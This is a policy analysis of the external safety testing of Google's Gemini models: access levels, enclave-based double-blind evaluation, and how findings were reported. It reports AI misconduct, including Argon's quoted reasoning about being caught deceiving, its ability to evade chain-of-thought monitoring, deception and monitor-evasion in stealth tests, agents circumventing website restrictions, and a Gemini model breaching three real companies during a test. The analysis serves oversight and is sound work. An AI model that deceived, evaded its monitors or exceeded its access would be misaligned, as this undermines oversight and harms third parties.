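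Two public statements refer to Argon without safeguards, but neither shows that testers had that version. In one, which thezvi quotes, Google draws conclusions about the "unmitigated model". That phrase describes the risk Google assessed and doesn't identify the version an outside tester received. The other, quoted by the Hindustan Times, promises Argon "without cyber guardrails" to Google's internal teams and the trusted defenders. They received the model to find and fix flaws in software, not to test whether the model is safe. Governments may also get versions with fewer safeguards than private testers do.

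Black-box access also rules out fine-tuning. A tester who can fine-tune a model can try to train away its refusals and check whether a little extra training brings out a dangerous skill that the ordinary model doesn't show. Without fine-tuning, the tester has to rely on prompting.

Testers of 1.5 Pro and 2.5 Pro also could not inspect the model's activations, the internal signals it produces while working on an answer. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which testers with this access could attack a model more effectively than testers who could only query it. Activations may also help testers detect deception, since testers without them have to judge the model's honesty from what it writes and does.

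### Query quotas

Gemini 2.5 Pro's testers had looser caps on queries than customers did. The caps could limit, for example, requests per minute or tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) per day. Google did not tell the Future of Life Institute how large the caps were. xAI described a similar arrangement, while Z.ai reported no limits on its testers' queries.

A cap matters more for automated tests, which can use up a quota quickly, than for manual ones, because a person typing questions is unlikely to reach a generous limit. Testers of 1.5 Pro used both methods. The evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro with about 75,000 prompts would have averaged 3,750 a day over 20 business days. Google didn't say how long it took, but the tester's quota was evidently large enough.

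Tests of agents, in which the model works through a task in many steps, are more demanding. In its cybersecurity tests of Gemini 3 Pro, Google made between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counted the challenge as solved if at least one succeeded. To apply the same standard, an outside tester would need a quota big enough for a similar number of attempts.

### What testers could see besides the answers

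The EU's code lists other things developers should consider giving outside testers, including the model's chain of thought, its system prompt, past evaluation results and engineering support. Google has disclosed little about any of these.

The raw chain of thought is the model's written reasoning before anyone shortens or summarises it. In its own review of Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning, Google rated 99.98% of transcripts as comprehensible and 99.85% as informative about the model's output. It didn't say whether the outside testers could read the same material. This omission matters because those testers were looking for deception, and a model's reasoning can show whether a false statement was a mistake or part of a plan.

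Seeing a model's reasoning can also change how testers interpret its good behaviour. thezvi quotes Argon as concluding that if it hijacked a compiler, "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". A tester who saw only Argon's actions would record good behaviour, but the quote suggests that it behaved well at least partly because it expected researchers to find out. Even access to the raw reasoning isn't a complete safeguard, since thezvi also reports that Argon can often defeat chain-of-thought monitoring when it has a motive, though doing so hurts its performance on hard tasks.

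Tools affect how capable a model appears. In Google's own cybersecurity tests, Gemini 3 Pro could run commands and Python scripts and search the web. With those tools, a model can try an attack, read the error message and try again, rather than only describe what it would do. The outside testers found Gemini 3 Pro faster than people at some "well-defined tool use", so it must have had tools in at least one of their tests. Google doesn't say which tools, or whether the testers supplied them.

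The system prompt is a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Testers who use an API can often write their own, which gives them more control but may make the model behave differently from the one in Google's app. Google hasn't said whether testers received the app's system prompt. Testers need it to measure how the app responds to a teenager asking about extremism, though they may not need it to measure whether the model can plan a cyberattack.

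Google compared the outside results for Gemini 3 Pro with its own, but it didn't say whether testers could make the same comparison. If an outside team got the model to solve six hard challenges and knew that Google had got it to solve eleven of similar difficulty, the team would have reason to suspect a fault in its own set-up. Without Google's figure, the team might conclude that the model was weak.

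Outsiders can examine a developer's reasoning as well as its scores. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala et al., 2026) describes a review of DeepMind's argument that a model was not capable enough to scheme. Google used a similar argument to play down the deception found in Gemini 3 Pro. The reviewers raised new concerns that materially affected the scope of DeepMind's argument and its usefulness for decisions. They also recommended what information developers should give reviewers. Their work is a good reason to give testers more than access to the model, since a flaw in the argument can matter even if every test score is correct.

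Google has disclosed details of engineering support only for 1.5 Pro. Testers regularly met Google's internal teams, presented their work and received feedback on what to evaluate next. Such meetings can help testers avoid technical mistakes, but they also give Google some influence over the direction of the tests. Developers know their own models unusually well, as OpenAI acknowledged when it said that differences in access and familiarity made it difficult to compare its models fairly with Anthropic's.

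### Testing the model and testing its safeguards

Testers need to turn off a model's safeguards to measure what it can do, but to test the safeguards themselves, they need them on and configured as they will be for customers. According to *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, most AI companies report only one of these types of test.

Google describes outside tests of what Gemini 3 Pro could do or tended to do, but it doesn't describe any of them as an attempt to break its filters. The test with 75,000 prompts comes closest, but what it measured depends on whether the filters were on, which isn't reported. The low rate of harmful answers reflects the model's own refusals only if the filters were off. Otherwise it describes the whole product, including the filters.

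Google wrote that the outside evaluations "confirmed the effectiveness of the current approach" to assessing and mitigating risks, but the tests it describes don't justify so strong a conclusion. They could support Google's view of how capable the model was, but they couldn't show that the filters would stop a determined attacker. Gemini 3 Pro had passed the alert threshold in cybersecurity, and the claim that mitigations substantially reduced the risk was Google's own assessment.

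Safeguard tests matter more for Argon than for Gemini 3 Pro. Google justified releasing Gemini 3 Pro largely on the grounds that it was below every CCL. Google could not rule out that Argon, without mitigations, was approaching two CCLs, so the case for releasing it depends more on the mitigations working.

Google's Argon safety report puts its sections on outside tests for particular risks alongside the capability assessments. The chapter on misuse safeguards has headings for coverage and for resistance to jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model past its restrictions), but none for outside testing. This suggests that Google mainly commissioned outside tests of capability, though headings are weak evidence and outsiders may also have contributed to the safeguard tests. The Italian technology site Punto Informatico (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon: protezioni contro usi illeciti del modello*, attributes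 the results on Argon's refusals of dangerous requests to Google's internal evaluations.

The Indian Express reported that Google promised to gather feedback from early testers while it adjusted Argon's guardrails. But the early group that Google described publicly was the cyber defenders, who were using the model without its cyber guardrails, so they were poorly placed to judge how well those guardrails worked.

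OpenAI made a clearer division for GPT-5 between testing safeguards and testing capabilities. It said that FAR.AI and Gray Swan tested resistance to jailbreaks and that UK AISI tried to get past the safeguards. Other organisations measured the model's capabilities. OpenAI also told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers had the standard API with its filters, an API without filters and a helpful-only or base version of the model, so it could provide a suitable set-up for either type of test.

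Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026) lists Carbon's scores in external evaluations, including 88.2% for finding vulnerabilities in real software and 54.8% for determining whether vulnerabilities can be exploited. Google says the evaluations ran without guardrails, so the scores describe what the model can do with fewer restrictions. They may not reflect what paying developers and businesses could do with Carbon after Google opened it to them in November (Kovacs, *Google Widens Gemini 4 Carbon Access After AI Agents Verify Signal Code*, 2026). A similar statement about guardrails would have made the outside safety tests of Gemini 3 Pro much easier to interpret.

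### The case for limiting access, and the case against

Companies do have good reasons to limit what testers receive. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, set out the risks in a paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. It draws on three workshops and on contributions from 39 experts, among them evaluators and people from AI companies. Hurel and colleagues identify seven categories of risk:

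- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- manipulation of the model
- jailbreaks and other ways past its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- compromised credentials
- access that persists when it shouldn't

They add weaponisation as a possible result. Their framework then compares these risks across six types of access, from simple queries to model internals, training data and computing infrastructure. They acknowledge that there may be risks no one has publicly identified, and their severity ratings are only indicative.

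Google supported the project, as the paper discloses, and has an interest in how people think about the dangers of outside access. Still, Hurel and colleagues call for access that is secure enough to make meaningful evaluation possible, and they complain that evaluators lack information they need. They propose limiting each tester to the access the work requires, setting time limits, and dividing responsibility for security between developers and evaluators. The framework covers private evaluators and independent researchers, but not government regulators.

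Charnock and colleagues describe some of the same dangers in more detail. A malicious tester could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. A tester who can see log-probabilities may be able to work out parts of a model's architecture, and a firm that tests for several companies could carry knowledge from one to another. Deeper access also takes up the developer's staff time. But Charnock and colleagues consider leaks unlikely and think companies can manage most of the risk with methods other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, records of who opened which files, and secure reading rooms.

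They also favour structured access, in which testers use some of the deeper methods through a controlled interface without receiving the model's weights. More ambitious versions would use secure enclaves, which are protected computing environments that let testers work with sensitive material without exposing it. Enclaves are still awkward to use, partly because everyone involved has to be online at the same time.

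Charnock and colleagues argue that better access makes testers less likely to miss a dangerous capability or to overstate one. They suggest that grey-box access may suit models with significant jumps in capability. Argon is plausibly such a model, since Google reported "a significant step up in capability" in its safety domains, as quoted by thezvi. The deepest access that Google has disclosed for private testers was on the older 2.5 Pro, and it did not include a helpful-only version of the model, which Charnock and colleagues include even in their lowest access level.

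The strength of the security argument depends on what Google withholds. It is strong for the weights, because anyone who stole them could run the model outside Google's control. It is also fairly strong for a helpful-only version of Argon, which might answer questions about biological weapons for anyone who stole a tester's password. But the same capabilities make it more important to learn what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. Google also gave selected defenders access to Argon without its cyber guardrails, so it evidently thinks vetting people can manage some of the risk. A helpful-only version would be a bigger step, because it would remove refusals in every field.

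Security is a weaker reason to withhold a system prompt or a summary of internal test results from a tester who has signed a confidentiality agreement. It also hardly explains why Google didn't publish the basic settings for Gemini 3 Pro, since an attacker would gain very little from learning that a tester had the filters off last autumn.

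## Could Google see the testers' questions?

A tester who queries Gemini through Google's API sends every question to Google's computers in readable form. Google says it neither logged nor kept the questions that outside testers sent to Gemini 2.5 Pro, or the model's answers, but testers have to take its word for that. In August 2026 Google announced a pilot of a method for hiding the questions from Google altogether, using a small model that was already public.

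### Why testers keep their questions secret

If test questions get into a model's training data, the model can learn the answers in advance, and its score no longer shows how it handles questions it hasn't seen. This problem, known as benchmark contamination, can happen by accident, for example if a company saves a tester's prompts in a log and later adds the log to its training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on Google's pilot, cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in roughly half of 31 models.

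A leak during testing can't affect the answers of the checkpoint being tested, because Google has already trained it. But if a later checkpoint or the next Gemini is trained on the leaked questions, reusing them will give misleading results. In a test of chemistry skills, the model would look more capable than it is, which might make Google too cautious. The error would be more dangerous in a test of refusals, where the model would look safer than it is because it could have learned to refuse those particular questions while still answering similar ones.

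Some questions are also sensitive even if nobody trains a model on them. For example, a government's test on biological weapons could reveal which methods its experts worry about.

Governments are also building their own question sets. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with CAISI (recently renamed CAISSI). A Scale executive said that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, so it was essential to use questions that no model had seen. Scale has since run DualChem on about 30 frontier models. If it used the developers' ordinary APIs, it sent those developers the questions it wants to keep secret.

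### Zero logging depends on trust

Google's promise about Gemini 2.5 Pro, as the Future of Life Institute reports it, has an exception for testers who agreed to share prompts and answers with Google so that it could assess and reduce risks. This is sensible, since Google can't easily fix a failure it can't see. But Google didn't say how many testers agreed. It also received raw data and evaluation materials after the tests, which probably included at least some of the questions.

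xAI and Z.ai also said they neither logged nor kept testers' inputs and outputs, and Anthropic says its outside testers use settings that prevent storage. OpenAI's stated promise is weaker than Google's, because OpenAI offers zero retention on request and only if it is technically feasible before release.

The EU's code goes a little further than Google's answer, which covers only logging and retention. Companies that sign the code promise not to store or analyse a tester's inputs and outputs without express permission. A company could analyse a prompt without storing it, for example with an automatic monitor that flags questions about weapons.

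No public source reports that anyone outside Google has checked whether the logging was off. A tester can't see what happens on Google's servers, and a contract helps only if the tester finds out that Google has broken it. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of the pilot, says that zero logging and contracts "have long kept external test prompts confidential", but gives no evidence. Trask and colleagues are more cautious, even though half of the 30 authors are affiliated with Google, and acknowledge that these arrangements require trust and might not prevent accidental leaks.

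Google could also give testers a copy of the model to run on their own computers, so that it never sees the questions, but developers guard their weights closely. Trask and colleagues know of no developer that has given an outside tester unprotected frontier weights to keep a benchmark secret.

### How the double-blind pilot worked

The pilot was meant to make it unnecessary for either side to hand its secrets to the other. Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of its smaller and cheaper models, and two organisations tested it separately:

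- The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes outside auditing of AI companies, used prompts from AILuminate. This is a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had ever processed, and covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm.
- The Singapore AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts to find out whether the model would produce content that is harmful in Singapore's context.

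The non-profit OpenMined supplied PySyft, the software that coordinated the two sides. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google was among its early funders. Anthropic and UK AISI had tried PySyft in 2024, but only with the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a public biology dataset.

The method relies on a secure enclave, which encrypts everything it holds in memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. In the pilot, the enclave ran on Google Cloud, on a machine with Intel's memory encryption and one NVIDIA H100 chip.

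The testers also need to know what software is running inside the enclave, because a badly designed program could copy their questions out. They check this through remote attestation. As the enclave starts, it computes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each layer of its software and produces a signed report of them. The testers compare these hashes with the expected ones before sending any data. They also supply a one-time number for the report, so nobody can pass off an old report as new.

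The procedure has seven steps:

1. Google gathers the model's weights and the code that runs it, while the tester gathers its prompts and its evaluation code.
2. One side starts the enclave and pays for it. Its only special power is that it can switch the enclave off.
3. Each side asks the enclave for a signed report on its software.
4. If necessary, the two sides exchange mock versions of the model or the benchmark, so that each can write code that works with the other's.
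5. Each side uploads its code and its secret material. It may black out parts of the code.
6. Each side reviews and approves the other's code. A tool checks that the blacked-out parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.
7. The enclave runs the test and releases the result to whichever side the two have agreed on, or to both.

Several keys protect the data along the way:

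| Key | Who holds it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Signing key | The chip, with a certificate from its manufacturer | Proves that a report came from a genuine enclave |
| Memory key | The chip, which destroys it when the enclave stops | Encrypts prompts and weights in memory |
| Connection key | The enclave, which creates it on starting | Ensures that a tester's encrypted connection ends inside that enclave |
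| Key to the prompts and answers | AVERI, in its own test | Keeps them unreadable to Google |

Google did not see the testers' prompts or the answers, and neither tester saw the weights. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), which summarises AVERI's own report on the pilot, says that only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers from its test.

The technical report doesn't give any scores, the number of prompts the testers used, or how often the model gave a harmful answer, so readers learn nothing from it about whether Flash-Lite is safe. MLCommons has published AILuminate results for other models. Its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, for example, gives Gemini 1.5 Pro the grade "Good".

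Trask and colleagues say the enclave adds less than 5% computing overhead, but they took that figure from a 2023 NVIDIA article and did not measure it in the pilot. They consider people's time the bigger obstacle, because both sides have to negotiate legal agreements and review each other's code.

### How far testers still had to trust Google

The enclave is meant to hide the testers' questions from Google, even though the computer belongs to Google. Enclaves exist for users who don't trust the owner of the machine. If everything works as designed, Google could read the questions only by colluding with the chip's manufacturer.

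The pilot fell short of that design in three ways, all of which Trask and colleagues disclose. First, the tool in step 6 could not check all of the code that ran the model. Google would have had to rebuild that code from openly available parts, which the team decided was too much work. AVERI knowingly accepted that, as a result, some of Google's code ran in the same enclave as the secret prompts without anyone outside Google being able to inspect it.

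The enclave's operating system was the second weakness. Its source code is public, and outsiders have validated Google's build process. But they can't build an identical copy, because each build requires Google's private signing keys. So although a tester can confirm that the enclave is running the version Google has approved, they can't independently prove which source code that version came from.

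Finally, the pilot relied on Google's own services to sign and verify the attestation report, although Miles Brundage argues in *The Launch of AVERI* that companies shouldn't "check their own homework" on safety. In the full design, each side checks the report itself and doesn't have to trust anyone else's verdict.

A determined and dishonest Google might have been able to access the testers' questions. But the pilot protected testers much better than zero logging does against carelessness, which is probably the more common danger. Under zero logging, a single wrong setting could save a tester's questions to disk, whereas in the pilot someone at Google would probably have had to plan the leak and hide it from AVERI and Singapore's institute.

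Google could reduce the remaining need for trust by using another company's cloud and letting testers verify the manufacturers' signatures themselves. A government could also run the test environment. The US standards agency NIST launched such a programme in July 2026, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. Developers submit their models, and NIST tests them on data the developers can't see. This protects the questions well, but developers have to trust NIST with their models.

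### Was it the model that customers use?

A tester can use attestation to check which software is running in the enclave, but not whether the weights Google uploads are the ones it uses for its customers. Trask and colleagues don't describe a way to check this. A hash of the weights would prove only that they stayed the same during the test, unless the tester also had a trustworthy hash of the model behind Google's public service.

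The model's name doesn't identify which version was tested either. Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Jun 2025)* lists a preview from 17 June 2025, and Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Sep 2025)* lists another version from 25 September. The technical report doesn't specify which version was in the enclave, or whether Google's safety filters were also running there.

When a model is already public, testers could partly check this themselves by sending the same harmless questions to the enclave and to the public service and comparing the answers. Large differences would be suspicious, but small ones would be hard to interpret because a model's answers often vary from one attempt to the next. This check wouldn't work before release because there is no public version to compare with.

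The method gives testers more control over the scores. AVERI graded the answers, so Google couldn't change a result or replace AVERI's harm ratings with its own. But Google has to approve the tester's code before a test can begin, and it can shut down the enclave if it started it. The contract still determines who may publish a score.

### A pilot on an old model

The pilot tested a model that Google had already released, so nothing that AVERI or Singapore's institute found could have influenced the decision to release it. Google announced the pilot on 27 August 2026, 14 months after the first preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 11 months after the September version. By then, Google had newer models in the same line. Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026) covers Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, from March 2026, and Vals AI (2026), which benchmarks new models, gives 21 July as the release date of Gemini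 3.5 Flash-Lite.

An old model was a reasonable choice for a first attempt, since a delay or technical failure would not hold up a launch. A pre-release test would be harder because both sides would have to finish the legal work and code review within an access window of perhaps a few weeks, and Google might have to repeat part of the work for each new checkpoint.

The procedure works well for a fixed list of questions, because both sides can approve the code and then let it run. It would be more awkward for an expert who reads each answer before deciding what to ask next, as some of Gemini's outside testers do when they look for weaknesses by hand.

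Model size is another obstacle. Flash-Lite ran on one chip, but the largest models need many, and every connection between those chips would have to be encrypted. Trask and colleagues call this the next step for the method.

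## Where did the findings go, and who decided what was published?

Outside testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro gave their findings to Google, whose staff then decided how serious they were and wrote them up. The Future of Life Institute describes the process, partly from Google's survey answers and partly from three pages of Google's technical report. It had four steps:

1. Each tester chose its own methods, which ranged from probing the model by hand to automated tests. Between them, the testers covered weapons, cybersecurity, autonomous systems and harm to society.
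2. The testers gave Google their analyses, raw data and evaluation materials.
3. Google's experts went through the model's answers and rated how harmful they were, using the company's safety frameworks and CCLs.
4. Google's staff wrote the reports.

Google has good reasons for rating the answers itself. Testers may use different scales, so what one firm calls severe another may call moderate, and Google has to compare all their results with the same thresholds. Its experts can also catch mistakes in the raw data, such as a recipe that a tester thought would work but that contains a fatal error.

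The same step lets Google overrule a tester without anyone else knowing. If a tester considered 40 answers seriously harmful and Google's experts agreed about only 10, Google could publish either number or neither. The process it described would not require it to mention the disagreement.

### Did anyone besides Google receive the findings?

Google mentions no other recipient in its account of the process. But the Frontier Model Forum probably saw at least one set of outside results, because it coordinated and helped pay for Panoplia Laboratories' biology trial. Google used preliminary results from the trial when it assessed Gemini 3 Pro.

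Google had also signed the Seoul commitments. According to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025), companies that signed pledged to give their home governments, in Google's case the US government, the details they couldn't publish. A private tester's findings on biological weapons would be an example, but Google didn't mention passing any on in its survey answers. Government institutes that test Gemini don't depend on this promise because they have their own results.

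### What Google published about Gemini 3 Pro

Google reported outside findings on Gemini 3 Pro in six areas:

| Area | What the testers found, in Google's summary | Google's comment |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Saves time for trained users; little or even negative value for others | Consistent with its own tests |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | "Moderate" potential for misuse | Consistent with its own tests |
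| Cybersecurity | Faster than people at some tasks, such as basic reverse engineering; weaker on hard tasks | Consistent with its own tests |
| Extremism and harm to democracy | "Low" rate of overtly harmful answers | A "useful complement" to its own tests |
| Sabotage of AI research | Better at it than earlier Gemini models, but unlikely to cause a catastrophe on its own | Its experts agreed |
| Deception | "Substantial propensity" in "certain limited circumstances" | Severe harm very unlikely |

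The only sample size in the summaries of these findings is the roughly 75,000 prompts on extremism and related subjects, which doesn't show how many answers were harmful. Many people would call a rate of either 0.1% or 1% low, but the first would mean 75 harmful answers and the second 750. The word "overtly" may also exclude answers that subtly encourage an extremist.

"Moderate" is the second of four ratings, above "minimal" and below "significant" and "catastrophic", but Google doesn't explain what qualifies a model for it. The testers loosely based their cybersecurity tasks on public catalogues of attack steps, such as MITRE ATT&CK. Google doesn't say how many tasks there were or how much faster the model was than people.

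Google gave much more detail about its own tests than about the outside ones. For AI research, it reported 24 runs per task and scores with 95% confidence intervals. For manipulation, it gave the number of participants and described how it measured changes in their beliefs. Readers can therefore judge the precision of Google's results, but not of the outside results it cites to support them.

Google said that its own results and the outside testers' were consistent, but this is hard to assess. In Google's tests on nuclear weapons, experts found the model's answers "generally accurate and actionable" but hardly more useful than the web. The outside testers, who assessed radiological and nuclear risks together, found that the answers weren't actionable or complete enough to help significantly. Both groups concluded that the danger was limited, but apparently for different reasons. The difference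 matters for the next model, because Google's reason would no longer hold if the answers added more to what is on the web, and the outside testers' reason would no longer hold if the answers became more practical.

Some secrecy is justified, since a list of the biology questions that Gemini answered well would help people who want to do harm. But publishing a deception rate or the number of cybersecurity tasks would give an attacker very little.

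Google had published brief summaries of outside work before. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) counts half a page on outside evaluations in a 17-page Google model card. The card's length and a paper linked to it suggest that it was Gemini 2.5 Pro's. According to the AI Agent Index, an independent catalogue of AI agents, Google also mentions "external raters" who look for problems in the Gemini app, but again doesn't name them.

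### How Google weighed the deception finding

Google thought Gemini 3 Pro was too clumsy for its deception to cause severe harm. Its reasoning comes from *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), in which Phuong and colleagues at Google argued that a misaligned model could cause such harm mainly by sabotaging code, research or people's decisions. To succeed, they argued, the model would need at least a basic understanding of its own situation and would have to hide its actions as well as the best humans can.

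Google's stealth tests measure that second ability. In one, the model works as a customer support agent and can close more tickets if it breaks the rules. A separate system occasionally checks for violations and penalises them, so the model scores best if it works out when it can break the rules without being caught. Gemini 3 Pro's poor results on these tests make Google's conclusion about severe harm plausible.

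The argument is weaker for everyday harm. A model needs stealth to fool a monitoring system, but many users have no such system. If Gemini tells a developer that it has tested a program when it hasn't, and the developer believes it, the deception works without stealth. Google recognised that something like this could happen when the model acts as an agent, and classed it as a possible effect on "user experience". That description may be fair if the developer only loses an afternoon, but it is too mild if the result is a fault in a hospital's software.

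Google also had no published limit that the finding could have exceeded. It did not set explicit risk acceptance criteria for misalignment because it considered the research too new. This is an honest reason, since nobody knows what rate of deception is safe. But without such criteria, no result from the outside testers, however bad, would automatically have counted against release. The testers could only report their findings, and Google decided whether they mattered.

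Google discussed the deception finding and the outside testers' finding on sabotage in separate chapters, and didn't consider them together in either. A model that is both better at sabotage and willing to deceive is more worrying than a model with just one of these traits.

On sabotage, Google reported the testers' own view of how bad the outcome could be, but on deception it reported only the view of its own experts. The testers may have agreed completely with those experts, and if they did, Google could have made its case much stronger by saying so.

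### What changed with Gemini 4 Argon

In Argon's safety report, Google included four sections on outside testing and one called "Working with Other Third Parties". Judging by the page numbers, these five sections occupy parts of at most nine of the report's 217 pages.

The table of contents shows that outside testing covered weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation, but not what the testers found, whether Google named or quoted them, or whether they approved Google's wording. Those details, if the sections themselves include them, would show whether Google had changed its practice since Gemini 3 Pro.

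Outside testing is less prominent in the chapter on loss of control, the danger that a model acts against its developers' wishes. The chapter's sections on capability thresholds, the automation of AI research and the overall risk have no heading for outside tests. With Gemini 3 Pro, outsiders had found the most troubling behaviour in tests for loss of control. Google may have covered such tests elsewhere, perhaps in the general section or in its separate assessment of Argon's alignment.

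Google said it had expanded its reporting because managing the risks of more capable models requires more public transparency. thezvi welcomed the report's length but was frustrated by its contents, and often had "no way to tell what they meant" when reading scores. He also accused Google of comparing Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and Gemini 3.1 Pro on others so that Argon always came out ahead. His clearest example was sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its users. These complaints are about Google's presentation in general, not specifically its summaries of outside tests. But if Google is selective with its own results, readers have reason to want the testers' own accounts too.

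### What testers may publish

Several other developers told the Future of Life Institute whether their testers could publish, and two of them also described how they summarise testers' findings:

| Developer and model | May testers publish? | Who controls the developer's summary? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Yes, without approval, if they independently test the released model; pre-release findings need approval | OpenAI, after testers check the facts |
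| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes, after Anthropic reviews and possibly redacts the text | Anthropic |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Yes, after xAI reviews and possibly redacts the text | Not stated |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Yes, without approval, once the model is out | Not stated |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not stated | Google |

The blank in Google's row could mean that its testers had no right to publish, that Google didn't answer the question, or that the institute left the answer out when it condensed the entry. OpenAI and xAI gave almost identical answers about review and redaction, as did OpenAI and Z.ai about publishing without approval, which suggests that the institute gave companies a fixed list of options. If so, Google probably saw the question, and the blank is weak evidence that its testers had no general right to publish.

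Google's outside testers very likely have some duty of confidentiality. OpenAI's testers work under a non-disclosure agreement until the model is released, and the EU's code calls for outside evaluators to follow strict confidentiality protocols. The important question is whether the duty of Google's testers continues after release. Keeping an unreleased model's features secret for a few weeks protects a legitimate business interest, but a permanent ban on discussing results would leave Google's summary as the only public account, even if the tester thought it misleading.

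OpenAI's system falls between these extremes. OpenAI decides what goes into its own document, but testers see its summary first and can correct errors. METR also published its full report on GPT-5, so readers can compare the two. In its account of Gemini 3 Pro's outside tests, Google doesn't refer readers to any tester's report or say that the testers checked its summaries.

Zvi, who writes the thezvi newsletter, made a less demanding proposal when Gemini 3 Pro came out. He argued that publicly named testers should be able to confirm the basic facts in Google's account and say that they saw no cause for alarm, and that their detailed reports could follow later. This would take a tester perhaps an hour and reveal nothing about its test questions, so it's hard to see a good objection. It might also help Google, because the testers' agreement would count for more than Google's own assurances.

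Google has been more open about outsiders who worked on models or arguments that were already public. In August 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) named all four partner organisations in its double-blind pilot, which used a released model. Because Google had published the argument by Phuong and colleagues, Barrett (2026) and six co-authors were able to write a signed, critical review of it with only limited engagement with Google.

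Anyone with access to a released model can test it without Google's help. In late October 2026, the firm Trajectory Labs gave agents running on Argon an impossible task and found that they repeatedly tried to get around restrictions on a website, according to Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni*. The firm published its findings. GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?* notes that Epoch AI, which owns the website, hadn't independently verified which model the agents used. The test took place after Argon's wide release on 13 October, so it couldn't have influenced the decision to release the model.

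Outsiders can sometimes publish scores even for Google models with restricted access. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first on its intelligence index while Google was still giving cyber defenders priority access. Artificial Analysis must have had some access, and it published exact scores under its own name. Safety results, however, can be more sensitive than scores for general knowledge.

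### The Irregular test

In May 2026 a Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies during an outside test. The public learned about it in September, and only because a newspaper asked.

The tester was Irregular, a security company in Tel Aviv formerly called Pattern Labs. It had worked on GPT-5 under its old name, but it was not among the testers that Isaac and Larter named for Google in December 2025. Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* reports that Irregular had told the model to get information from a fictional company. A real company had the same name, and the test system was connected to the internet by mistake. The model entered the real company's network and, in two other runs, the systems of two more companies.

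Accounts differ on how far the model broke out of the test. Gulf News describes a connection accidentally left open, while Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* describes a loophole that the model found and used. An open connection would mainly be a failure by the people who set up the test, but finding and using a loophole would also reveal something about the model. Google could settle the matter by publishing a technical account, as OpenAI did after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

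It's also unclear whether the model was unreleased at the time. Google told The Wall Street Journal only that the model wasn't its latest, and neither Google nor Irregular identified the version. A model that was unreleased in May could have come out over the summer and been superseded by September. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, for example, came out in July. The test may equally have been a pre-release check or routine work on a model that customers already had.

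Irregular told Google about the breaches in late July, about two months after they happened and after reports of the Hugging Face attack. If Irregular had handed over its raw data after the test, as testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro did, Google may have had the evidence for weeks without noticing it. If it didn't, Google relied on Irregular to find and report the problem. Either explanation raises doubts about how closely anyone was reading the records of these tests.

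Three other developers had similar incidents in Irregular's test environments and disclosed them sooner. At the end of July, Anthropic announced that it had reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. It named Irregular and blamed a misunderstanding between the two companies, according to Euronews' *Anthropic admits its most powerful AI model hacked into three organisations' systems* (2026). EDRM's *Recent AI Evaluation Incidents Expose Gaps in Containment, Configuration and Evidence* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed a case on 4 August and that Meta had disclosed one by the end of that month.

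Google confirmed its own case on a Friday in the second half of September, after the Journal's report, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. Google had known for at least seven weeks by then. It said it had informed the three companies and the authorities, and had worked with Irregular to change the testing process.

Google gave several reasons for not disclosing the incidents publicly. It said that the hacks had caused no harm and that the model had stopped each time it realised it was inside a real company's systems. For that reason, Google didn't regard the incidents as misalignment. It compared them to a bug bounty, in which researchers find security flaws and report them to the company.

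The comparison doesn't work very well because a company that runs a bug bounty invites people to look for flaws, whereas these three companies were targets by accident. The model's decision to stop is a good sign if Google's description is right, but the model had already got in. The lack of damage is a better argument, and telling the victims was more urgent than telling the public. But once it had told them, Google could have published an account without naming them, as Anthropic did. Google was preparing to launch Argon, a model with much stronger cyber capabilities, so the public had good reason to want to know how an earlier Gemini model had behaved.

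Irregular didn't publish straight away either. It explained in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it had timed the statement so that it and "some of the relevant parties" could complete their disclosure processes, but it didn't specify there whether Google was one of them. A tester that relies on AI developers for business has a reason to let them speak first, and giving them some time is normal practice in computer security. But if a developer decides not to speak, as Google initially did, a tester that waits for it may never publish what it knows.

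## What terms apply when governments test Gemini?

Government testers need a developer's permission to test an unreleased model, even though, unlike Irregular, they don't depend on AI developers for their income. Google gives that permission voluntarily in the United States and Britain. Most of what the public knows about the terms comes from short announcements and from press reports that rely on unnamed officials.

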